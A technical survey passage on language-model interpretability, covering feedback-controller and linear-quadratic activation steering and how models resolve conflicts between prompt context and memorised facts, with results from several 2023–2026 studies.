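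The derivative term adds a multiple of the change in the error since the previous layer. When the error is falling quickly, this term is negative and reduces the push before the value overshoots. In the last column, a derivative gain of 0.2 lowers the peak from 15.0 to 14.4. The benefit depends on the other gains. When the integral gain is 0.2, the same derivative gain raises the peak from 11.6 to 11.7.

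Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply all three terms to steering vectors:

u(l) = K_P r(l) + K_I [r(0) + … + r(l−1)] + K_D [r(l) − r(l−1)].

Here r(l) is the mean activation on prompts with the desired behaviour minus the mean on prompts without it, and the K's are the gains. The paper shows that several common steering methods use only the proportional term. It also proves, under the approximation that each layer is linear, that using this term alone leaves a steady error whenever the layers keep adding a disturbance. In the scalar example, the disturbance is the 2 units that each layer removes from a value of 10. The integral term can cancel only the part of a disturbance that a push can reach through the layer's linear map.

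To illustrate this, they steered a Llama 3 architecture with random weights and 150 layers. Proportional control left part of the initial error. Adding the integral term removed the rest after a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. This confirms the theory, but in a network much deeper than most language models, so it is weak evidence that the error would vanish by the last layer of an ordinary one. They also ran the comparison on the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers.

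The method is also less of a feedback controller than its name suggests, because its vectors don't change once they are computed. In the sequential version, Nguyen and colleagues compute each layer's vector by steering the earlier layers on a set of training prompts and measuring the mean difference that remains at that layer. A new prompt gets the same push however far its activations are from the target, so Skifstad and colleagues describe the method as effectively open-loop.

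Feedback can also run across time steps rather than layers. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the three terms in models that control robots, where the push at each time step depends on the errors measured so far. A robot can act for many more time steps than its network has layers, so an integral term has more steps in which to take effect.

### Planning the push with a linear model

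A controller that only reacts to errors does not account for how later layers will change its push. Skifstad and colleagues plan for these changes with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering that needs a linear model of each layer and an objective to minimise.

The linear model is

δ(l+1) ≈ A(l)δ(l) + u(l),

where δ is the activation's deviation from a reference and A is the layer's Jacobian at that reference. The reference is the mean activation on prompts with the desired behaviour. They steer only the last token position, at every layer.

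The cost adds up, over the layers,

δᵀQδ + uᵀRu.

The matrix Q sets the penalty on deviations and R the penalty on interventions. A calculation that runs backwards from the last layer gives each layer a gain matrix K, which determines the push for a given deviation. For example, if only one layer remains and it would shrink a deviation of −10 to −8, the best push under equal penalties is 4 (a gain of 0.40), which leaves −4. If interventions are penalized four times as heavily as deviations, the best push is 1.6, which leaves −6.4. One layer earlier, the gain under equal penalties rises to 0.46, because a correction there also reduces the later deviation.

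While the model runs, the controller measures the tracking error and adds

u(l) = e(l)K(l)v(l).

The push is feedback because it depends on the current activation, and it need not point along v. But it has no integral term, so a persistent disturbance can still leave a steady error.

Computing Jacobians for every new prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from prompt to prompt. To test that, they sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared their dominant output directions, weighted by strength, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about one concept, such as clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. They used random matrices as the baseline for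 chance alignment, and found similar results in other small models.

A single linear model is therefore a fair approximation near both ends of the stack and a rough one in the middle. The score covers only the strongest directions. It also compares Jacobians at activations from ordinary prompts, so it doesn't directly test how well the linear prediction holds for a large push.

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on the deviation:

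‖δ(l)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(l,1)‖ ‖δ(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(l,i+1)‖ (‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖δ(i)‖²),

where the sum runs over all earlier layers i. The matrix Φ is the product of A − K over the layers in between, so it describes how much of an error survives under control. The term ε arises because passing one layer's mean activation through the layer doesn't give exactly the next layer's mean. L measures curvature, which the linear model ignores. If control halves the deviation at every layer and the other terms add at most 0.2 each time, an initial deviation of 10 is at most 0.70 after five layers and can't stay above 0.4 for long.

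In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from sampled runs, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for very different prompts. It describes when errors should fade, but it assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference. The formula used in the steering experiments corrects only the error along v, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold there either.

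### Results and side effects

On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, Nguyen and colleagues' method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama-3-8B. A proportional method that also computes its vectors layer by layer reached 0.68% for Gemma and 1.21% for Llama. Most of the reduction thus comes from proportional steering, and the two methods differ by about as much as the standard deviations across runs.

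Skifstad and colleagues used the same kind of toxicity test. They scored truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. They measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under another language model (here Mistral 7B). A large increase in perplexity usually indicates less fluent text. Each cell gives the value before and after linear-quadratic steering.

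| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity, toxicity test | Truthfulness score | MMLU (%), truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.40 → 0.12 | 8.96 → 22.35 | 41.6 → 60.6 | 67.8 → 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
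| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

The side effects depend on the model and the task. Steering towards truthfulness lowered MMLU scores by more than 7 points on the two largest models in the table, but did not lower Llama-3-8B's score. On Qwen2.5-3B, toxicity steering more than doubled perplexity, which Skifstad and colleagues could not explain. Toxicity steering also had a weaker effect on the largest model they tried, Llama-3.1-70B, where toxic outputs fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. The vectors transferred to a second dataset of toxic comments, where Llama-3-8B's share of toxic outputs fell from 7.18% to 0.24%.

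To test whether planning helps, they built a PID controller that measures the same error while the model runs. On Llama-3.2-1B, both controllers reduced toxic outputs to 0.04%, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 11.9 with the planned linear-quadratic method and to 192 with PID. On Qwen2.5-14B, the PID controller had the lower perplexity (8.2 against 9.0) but left five times as many toxic outputs.

In a third experiment, they chose a concept, gave the model the opening "Once upon a time" 500 times, and had a language model judge how many of the stories were relevant to the concept. The share of relevant stories changed with the setpoint, but by different amounts for different concepts. Experimenters therefore can't predict from a small tracking error how strongly the behaviour will change, so a study should report both the tracking error and the change in behaviour.

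As steering gets stronger, it eventually damages the output more than it improves the intended effect. When *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) increased the steering strength on Gemma-2 2B, the intended effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. Rescaling each steered activation to its original length reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. Some of the damage therefore occurs because steered activations differ in length or direction from those the model normally produces. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds on the same idea and models the loss of capability as a growing distance from the region that natural activations occupy, but it assumes this relationship from the start.

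The damage also depends on the direction of the change. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses activation statistics to estimate which directions cause more damage when disturbed. It then finds the least disruptive change that preserves the activation's length and reaches a specified alignment with the steering direction.

According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers usually choose the steering strength by ad hoc tuning. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The experimenter sets a limit on capability loss, picks the layer and strength that most increase the target behaviour within that limit, and then runs held-out tests without changing either afterwards. This prevents the experimenter from reporting a setting that only happened to do well on the test prompts.

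### Reaching a target with and without help

A successful steering experiment shows that a controller can drive a layer to a target, but not that the model would move the layer there on its own. In the scalar example, the controller with an integral term holds the value at 10. If the experimenter switches the controller off, the value falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, because the target is part of the controller.

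Suppose instead that each layer computed 0.8x + 2. The value would then approach 10 without any controller, and return to 10 after a disturbance. With the integral controller attached, both networks would end at 10 with no tracking error, but the push would stay at 2 in the first network and fall to zero in the second. An experimenter can't distinguish the networks by tracking error alone, so the results should also include the size of the push.

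Steering also puts the model in states it may never reach by itself. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. The possible prompts are countable, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steered activation almost never lands exactly on one. Even a steering vector designed to reach such a point at one token misses at the next.

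The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't show how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one. A prompt could still produce nearly the same activation, or the same behaviour through different activations. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models, by trying to invert the steered activations and by adding many examples to the prompt, but the distances to the steered activations stayed well above zero. These searches cover only a small part of all possible prompts, but they are better evidence than the theorem that the gap is not negligible.

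## Where contradictory inputs compete

The activation at the end of a prompt combines information from many earlier words. Measuring integration involves finding how much each word affects a layer, and what the layers do when two sources of information conflict.

### How far back a layer reaches

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured the reach of each layer by swapping single words. They ran a model on a text, replaced one word with another that was likely in the same context, and ran the model again. The two runs are identical before the swapped word, because the activations at each word depend only on that word and earlier ones. From the swapped word on, they recorded how much each number in a layer's activation changed. For each distance Δ from the swapped word, they averaged the size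 of the change over many texts and swaps, then divided by the average at the swapped word itself. The resulting curve, called an integration window, starts at 1 and falls towards zero at distances where the swapped word has little effect.

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the best-fitting formula combined two kinds of decline:

window(Δ) ≈ c / (Δ + 1)^p + (1 − c) exp(−qΔ).

The first term is a power law, which falls more and more slowly with distance. The second is exponential, so each additional word shrinks it by the same factor and it soon becomes negligible. The constant c sets the share of each term, and p and q set how fast they fall. The table below uses round values near the medians from GPT-2's early layers (c = 0.1, p = 1, q = 4) and from its middle and late layers (c = 0.27, p = 0.5, q = 0.7).

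| Words since the swap | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The median of c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, so the shift from exponential to power-law windows is only partial. But the power law fades so slowly that in the last layer it accounts for about 20 times as much of the total influence as the exponential. LLaMA, a larger model, showed a similar shift. In an untrained network, every word had about the same influence at any distance, so the windows come from training.

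Skrill and Norman-Haignere also used texts made of five 12-word sentences, without punctuation or capital letters. In early layers a word's influence depended only on its distance. In later layers it also dropped at sentence boundaries.

An integration window measures the size of a word's effect but not what that effect is. Replacing "dog" with "cat" may change hundreds of numbers in an activation without creating a choice between two answers. To find out which input determines the answer, researchers need prompts whose inputs support different answers.

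### Building a conflict

Most of these experiments use a context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They included a fact only if the model completed it correctly without the false sentence.

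If researchers don't first check that a model can recall a fact, they can mistake a missing memory for reliance on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on several kinds of facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. When the prompt named a wrong author, these models almost never gave the right one, but they had no memory for the prompt to override. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so a false prompt about those facts did conflict with their memory.

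The next step is to apply a lens to the last token position at every layer and subtract the memorised answer's score from the context answer's score. Fouilhé and colleagues did this with the logit lens on questions about capitals. In all four model families, a decisive gap between the scores appeared only in the second half of the network, though the logit lens could miss an earlier one.

Attribution then divides the final gap among the parts of the model, whose outputs add up in the residual stream. In the two-word example, the stream entered a layer as (2, 1), attention added (0.5, −1) and the feed-forward sublayer added (0.5, 1). If no layers follow and we ignore normalisation, the incoming stream, attention and the feed-forward sublayer contribute −0.5, −0.75 and +0.25 to purple's logit minus green's, for a total of −1. Attention moved the gap towards green, and the feed-forward sublayer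 moved it slightly towards purple. Researchers can also split attention's contribution by head.

These contributions include only a component's direct effect on the output. A head can also change what later layers compute, so researchers still have to test high-scoring heads by scaling or removing them.

### Heads for memory and heads for context

Early studies looked for individual heads that favour one source. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired countries with wrong capitals, as in "The capital of Poland is London", to make almost 63,000 prompts. Among the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, they identified one in layer 15 that favoured the memorised capital. Multiplying this head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88% and reduced memorised answers to 4%. Promoting the memorised answer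 was harder. Because a negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, the experiment shows that one head can control the choice, but not that the head's normal output decides the answer.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traced where the competing answers come from by blocking attention from the last token to selected words. In GPT-2 XL, the last token first received information about the question, then drew on the false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", in the middle and late layers. When the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made the correct answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less likely. The false sentence had therefore supported both answers, because "France" gave the model a second place from which to retrieve "Paris".

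Jin and colleagues distinguished memory heads, which retrieve the memorised answer, from context heads, which copy the answer in the prompt. Across eight models, removing selected context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads instead raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

A model can also reach the same answer by recalling it or by copying it from the prompt, and the output alone doesn't show which. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention showed that the model now mostly copied the answer from the true sentence and no longer retrieved it from the country's name.

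Ortu and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, in which the false answer won on 96% of prompts. Attention contributed more to the false answer's lead than the feed-forward sublayers did, and the early layers contributed almost nothing. Two heads, in the last two layers, supplied about 70% of all contributions favouring the true answer. Both attended mainly to the false answer and lowered its logit, rather than retrieving the true one. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised it to about 50%.

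These heads reduce copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of the results, then found that strengthening the heads suppressed the correct answer when the prompt contained a true statement. Suppose such a head lowers the logit of any colour in the prompt by 2. With "grass is purple" in the prompt, "green" gains 2 relative to "purple", and with "grass is green", it loses 2. The head performs the same computation both times, but it looks like a memory head or a falsehood detector only when the statement is false.

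Two other results show limits to the division of labour between heads. Campregher and colleagues found that a head's effect depends on the subject matter, more so in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and found that its heads were much less specialised. Having a few heads with clear roles may therefore be typical of the older models on which most of this work began.

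### When a head's role reverses

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when only the form of the conflict changes. They asked a 26-layer Gemma model about capitals using three kinds of prompt: one with no false claim, one with a single false sentence, and one with a coherent paragraph that supported the false claim with invented evidence.

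The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence, and gives the change for each.

| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

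The effect reversed for the last two heads. By Jin and colleagues' definition, they acted as memory heads when the conflicting context was a sentence and as context heads when it was a paragraph. Li and colleagues use the labels the opposite way, but the reversal is the same. General copy suppression doesn't obviously explain the reversal, because the context supports the false answer in both cases. Li and colleagues attribute it to the activations the heads receive from earlier layers.

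Whole sublayers were no more consistent. Only six of the 26 attention sublayers and one feed-forward sublayer made the memorised answer more likely on all three kinds of prompt when removed, and no complete layer did.

The effects of removing several heads also don't add up. With a coherent paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so removing a given head may have a different effect once others are gone.

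A label such as "memory head" therefore describes what a head did on one set of prompts, and it can be wrong for prompts that pose the same conflict in another form. To claim that a head has a fixed role, researchers would have to show that its effect keeps the same sign across several kinds of conflict and on prompts without conflict. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects heads by this test. It saves the selected heads' outputs in one run and adds scaled copies of them in a second, which avoids the interference between removals. The reversals do not invalidate Jin and colleagues' pruning, because removing a group of heads can have a reliable overall effect even if some of them change roles. The pruning also worked when Jin and colleagues rewrote the false sentence as a longer document.

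Conflicts can also arise within a model's own memory, when its training data contained contradictory facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which heads to edit for these conflicts. JuICE needed only a few heads, while patching-based methods sometimes needed more for a similar result. Specialised heads were more common when the researchers had taught the models conflicting facts about invented people than when the conflicts concerned real entities. Artificial facts make the experiment easier to control, but they may also make heads look more specialised than they usually are.

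### Contradictory examples in the prompt

Both sides of a conflict can also come from the prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) showed models several examples of an unknown operation, such as "3 ? 5 = 8", followed by a new problem. One example fitted a different operation, as "2 ? 4 = 8" fits multiplication. The preliminary check is reversed here, since the models had to perform at chance without examples to ensure that they could not answer from memory.

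Across this and a similar task with invented words, one bad example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still dropped when there were seven good examples and one bad one. When the bad example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the bad example's operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, so most of these errors were not random.

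Linear probes detected both operations, most clearly in the early and middle layers. For the logit lens, Jiao and colleagues changed the prompts to ask for the operation itself. The lens showed almost nothing until the late layers, where the probabilities of both operations rose together. In the last layer they report, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong operation 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0.00 when all examples were good.

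Jiao and colleagues conclude that models first encode the conflict and resolve it later. The results fit this account, but the difference in depth may partly come from the methods used to measure it, because a trained probe can decode information in formats that the logit lens cannot.

Their ablations provide separate evidence. One group of heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attends strongly to particular examples and changes its output a lot when one of them is bad. A second group, mostly in late layers, supports the correct operation less when a bad example is present. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing eight heads of the first group improved accuracy under conflict by a relative 11%, while removing eight random heads reduced it by 2%. Removing early heads also weakened the late heads' reaction to the bad example, which suggests the two groups belong to one pathway. But in Qwen3-4B, removing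 either group improved accuracy by less than 2%, so most of the damage there must involve other components.

### When one source is a picture

Models that process images can be used to test timing, because they can take more layers to identify an object in a picture than to process its name. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and asked about the object either by name or with a photo. They used only cases in which the model could identify the object and recall the true fact when nothing contradicted it.

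The models tended to follow the false statement when the question used a name and to answer from memory when it used a picture. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on the locations of buildings, where it gave the memorised answer 2% of the time for names and 83% of the time for pictures. The size of the gap varied greatly between models and types of question, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost none on the same buildings.

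To explain this, Paraselli and colleagues first removed feed-forward sublayers at the tokens for the name or picture, five layers at a time, and measured the log-probability of the memorised answer minus that of the false one. Removing early or middle sublayers shifted this score strongly towards the false answer for pictures, but much less for names. Without a conflict, these sublayers help to retrieve facts for both pictures and names, so something must reduce their contribution when the prompt contradicts a fact about a named object.

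They then blocked the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, which made the memorised answer much more likely. To test whether attention acts through the feed-forward sublayers, they repeated the edit while holding the outputs of those sublayers at their values from the unedited run, and most of the effect disappeared. So in the unedited model, attention to the false statement changes what the feed-forward sublayers add, which weakens retrieval of the true fact. Blocking the same attention for pictures had little effect.

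Paraselli and colleagues propose that models take so long to identify pictured objects that the suppression comes too late. To test this, they copied a picture's activations from a late layer into the first layer, so that the model started with an object it had already identified. The share of memorised answers fell close to the level for names. However, this edit puts activations where they never naturally occur, and it could have reduced memorised answers by damaging the model's knowledge of the object. A test that changed only the prompt gave a result consistent with the proposal. The models followed the false statement more often when it referred to the identical picture, and a different picture of the same object had a weaker effect.

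### What happens to the losing answer

When a model gives one of two competing answers, the other may have lost in several ways. A layer may have overwritten it, so that later layers no longer contain it, or it may never have been fully written. It may have built up until a component near the output suppressed it. Or it may have stayed strong to the end, but the chosen answer was stronger. The table gives invented numbers for a 28-layer model that answers "purple" to the question about grass. Each number is a word's logit minus the average logit of unrelated colours. This baseline matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

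| Fate of "green" | Green, layer 15 | Green, layer 25 | Green, output | Purple, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Suppressed late | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Outvoted | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Purple leads by 3 at the output in every row, so the usual score, the final logit difference, can't distinguish the three cases. Tracking each answer's logit separately through the layers can reveal the difference, as long as the lens can read those logits.

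Interventions provide a second test. Suppose an experimenter removes whatever supports purple after layer 25. Green then wins by 4 if it was outvoted, but does no better than any unrelated colour if it was overwritten or suppressed. Removing the late component that lowers green would restore green only if it was suppressed.

The experiments on names and pictures come closest to the first case. When the question uses a name, the false statement weakens retrieval of the true fact before the answer forms, though Paraselli and colleagues did not test whether traces of the fact remain readable. The two heads in GPT-2 are an example of late suppression, since they lower the logit of the copied answer in the last two layers. Jiao and colleagues' lens readings look like outvoting, because the wrong operation still has an average probability of 0.22 near the output. However, that average could also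 come from a mixture of prompts, with the wrong operation dominant on some and almost gone on others, and only readings for individual prompts could settle this.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested whether models keep their own correct answers when a software tool returns a wrong one. They asked factual questions first without the tool, then again after it had returned a wrong answer. Four instruction-tuned models kept their correct answers in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. In a sample of 120 responses that repeated a wrong tool result, none mentioned the disagreement.

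To see whether the model's own answer was still available, they applied the Jacobian lens at the last position of the prompt and recorded the answer's best rank across a wide band of layers. The table covers only cases where this answer did not appear in the prompt, since copying could otherwise explain a high rank. As a control, they ranked the model's answers to other questions the same way.

| Model | In top 20 when it followed the tool | In top 20 when it kept its answer | Median rank of control answers |
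|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 of 26 | 11 of 11 | 421 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 36,598 |

In Llama and Gemma, the correct answer almost always ranked near the top, even when the model went on to repeat the tool's mistake, so the problem in these cases was not a lack of knowledge. But this doesn't show that the correct answer was outweighed, because Varlamov and colleagues used the best rank from any layer in the band. In the table of invented numbers, for example, green would count as ranking high because of its rank at layer 15, whatever happened to it in later layers. The correct answer was therefore available at some depth, but it may not have lasted until the output.

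The lens missed the answer in all seven cases in which Qwen then gave it, so the zero for Qwen can't show that the answer was absent in the other cases, or that it was overwritten. The reading position may partly explain the misses, because the prompt asked for a marker word before the answer. To demonstrate overwriting, researchers would need a method that finds the answer when the model is about to use it but not when the model follows the tool. A newly trained probe would be a better choice than a lens.

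Reading layers very close to the output has the opposite weakness. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studied models that had retrieved a page with up-to-date information, such as someone's new football club, but sometimes still gave the outdated answer. Lens scores for the old and new clubs, averaged over the upper third of the layers, differed clearly between successful and failed updates. In the second-to-last layer, the answer with the higher lens score matched the model's own answer in about 85% of cases, with both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. A reading this late mostly repeats the outcome, so it shows little about how the other answer lost.

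The tool conflicts in Llama and Gemma still need two tests. The first is to plot the correct answer's rank at each layer for each prompt, and the second is to remove the late layers' support for the tool's answer. If the correct answer stays highly ranked until the last layers and becomes the model's output after the removal, then it originally lost because the tool's answer had more support in the late layers.

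## What decides between context and memory

The heads and sublayers that supply the two competing answers may all depend on an earlier step. If a model first chooses between context and memory and then retrieves the matching answer, a single number in the residual stream could encode that choice. Changing the number would then switch the answer on any question. Several groups have found directions in the residual stream that control the choice in this way, but few have tested whether unedited models use them.

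### A knob with one dimension

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer from either context or memory, as instructed. Each prompt contained a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. After "The capital of France is London", the right answer to a question about France's capital was Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. The model scored 95% on pair accuracy, which counts an example only if the model answers correctly under both instructions.

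To find which layers determine the choice, they patched attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from context to memory or back. The context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the instruction, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer that fits it.

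They then used a form of distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16, such that swapping the projection onto u between two such prompts also swapped their answers. Next, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the projection to 6 to make the model use context, or to −6 to make it use memory. Pair accuracy was 83%, so setting the projection came close to replacing the written instruction.

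The same direction worked on models without this fine-tuning. On the ordinary instruct model it reached 73%, well above that model's score with the written instruction. The base model did better than the steered fine-tuned model with ten worked examples in its prompt, but scored 0% without examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. In all cases, control was better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when the context changed only an intermediate step, such as "5 + 1 = 8" in a question about (5 + 1)/2.

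These results show that u influences the model's answer, though as with other directions trained by DAS, the effect of editing it may be larger than that of natural variation. In unedited models, the distance between the projections onto u under the two instructions had a correlation of 0.91 with pair accuracy across model versions, so the models that are good at the task separate the instructions along u. But every natural contrast in the study came from an instruction naming the source to use, and most real conflicts include no such instruction.

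### Control through sparse features

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) compares cases where the model answered from the context with cases where it answered from memory. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of directions called features. An autoencoder may have over 100,000 features for one layer, but only a few have a weight above zero on any given input.

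They sorted conflict prompts by whether the model had followed the context or its memory. For each feature, they computed the mutual information between its weight and this outcome, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They kept the features with the highest mutual information and labelled each with the outcome for which its average weight was larger.

To push a model towards memory, the method lowers the context features and raises the memory features. It subtracts each context feature's usual weight, stopping at zero, and raises any memory feature that is below its usual weight up to that weight. For example, if a context feature is at 3 and usually at 2, and a memory feature is at 1 and usually at 4, the changes are −2 and +3. The method multiplies these changes by an adjustable strength before applying them.

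The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended source, before and after the edit. Both datasets pair questions with passages that contain a substituted answer.

| Model and dataset | Pushed towards memory | Pushed towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQSwap | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQSwap | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
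| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

The edit worked best in the middle layers, where a probe was also most accurate at detecting whether the passage contradicted the model's memory. The edit had to both remove the unwanted features and add the wanted ones. When Zhao and colleagues did only the removal, the models gave neither answer, and when they did only the addition, the models did worse than with no edit.

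Mutual information measures correlation, so it can select features that accompany the choice without affecting it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested this by steering the selected features of Gemma-2-9B one at a time. Most had weak effects. In layers 30 and 31, some single features worked better than the whole set, and in layer 30 the most effective one ranked fairly low on mutual information. Zhang and colleagues then kept only features that many of the others activate, up to the layer with the strongest single feature. This left eight features for Gemma, which outperformed the large sets. The tests only steered the model towards context, on questions where it had ignored the context.

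### One direction for every conflict?

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used a simpler method that needs neither DAS nor autoencoders. They took the mean activation on questions asked alone and subtracted the mean on the same questions with a contradicting passage. They then added multiples of this vector at the layer where the two means differed most in direction. On NQ-Swap, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of memorised answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, compared with 53.5% for the knob and 58.7% for sparse features.

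The NQ-Swap vector transferred unevenly to other datasets. It raised memorised answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. Steering the opposite way, towards the context, helped Llama use retrieved documents that contained deliberately false evidence (62% to 82%), but hardly changed its score on a test of following formatting rules (33.6% to 35.0%).

Part of the vector may represent only the presence of a passage. Lou and colleagues computed two control vectors without any contradiction, one from passages that supported the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. On the dataset with the largest effect, these produced about 80% of the original vector's gain in memorised answers. When used to push the model towards context, they produced less than a fifth of the gain, so the conflict itself mattered more there. Lou and colleagues describe the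 direction as a control axis, not a complete mechanism.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, object that context and memory do not always compete. On a single scale where high means context and low means memory, a middle value could mean that the answer uses both or neither. The projections onto a single learned direction overlapped for conflicting, agreeing and complementary sources, with averages near zero.

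Islam and colleagues therefore trained two perpendicular directions, one for each source. In 83% to 96% of cases, setting both projections reproduced the answers the models gave under written instructions. Researchers can still use the knob to choose which source a model follows when the two conflict, but they can't tell from its value how much each source contributed to an answer.

### The same claim with more or less authority

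Shih and colleagues studied what determines whether an unedited model answers from context or memory. They kept a false claim fixed and varied how much authority the prompt gave it, for example "The grass is definitely purple" versus "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B gave the claimed colour on about 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones.

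They estimated the authority direction from other prompts, in which the claim was true. The model answers green whether a prompt presents the claim that the grass is green as definite or as a rumour, so the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of prompt can't simply encode which source the model followed. A direction estimated from the model's choices in a conflict could have that problem.

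Steering along this direction strongly affected context-following on conflict prompts. Adding four times the mean difference at layer 21 raised it from 0.14 to 0.76 on low-authority prompts, and subtracting three times the difference lowered it from 0.90 to 0.06 on high-authority prompts. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. The claimed colour gained more than any of the other 11 candidates on 76% of prompts, so the steering did not just favour one colour.

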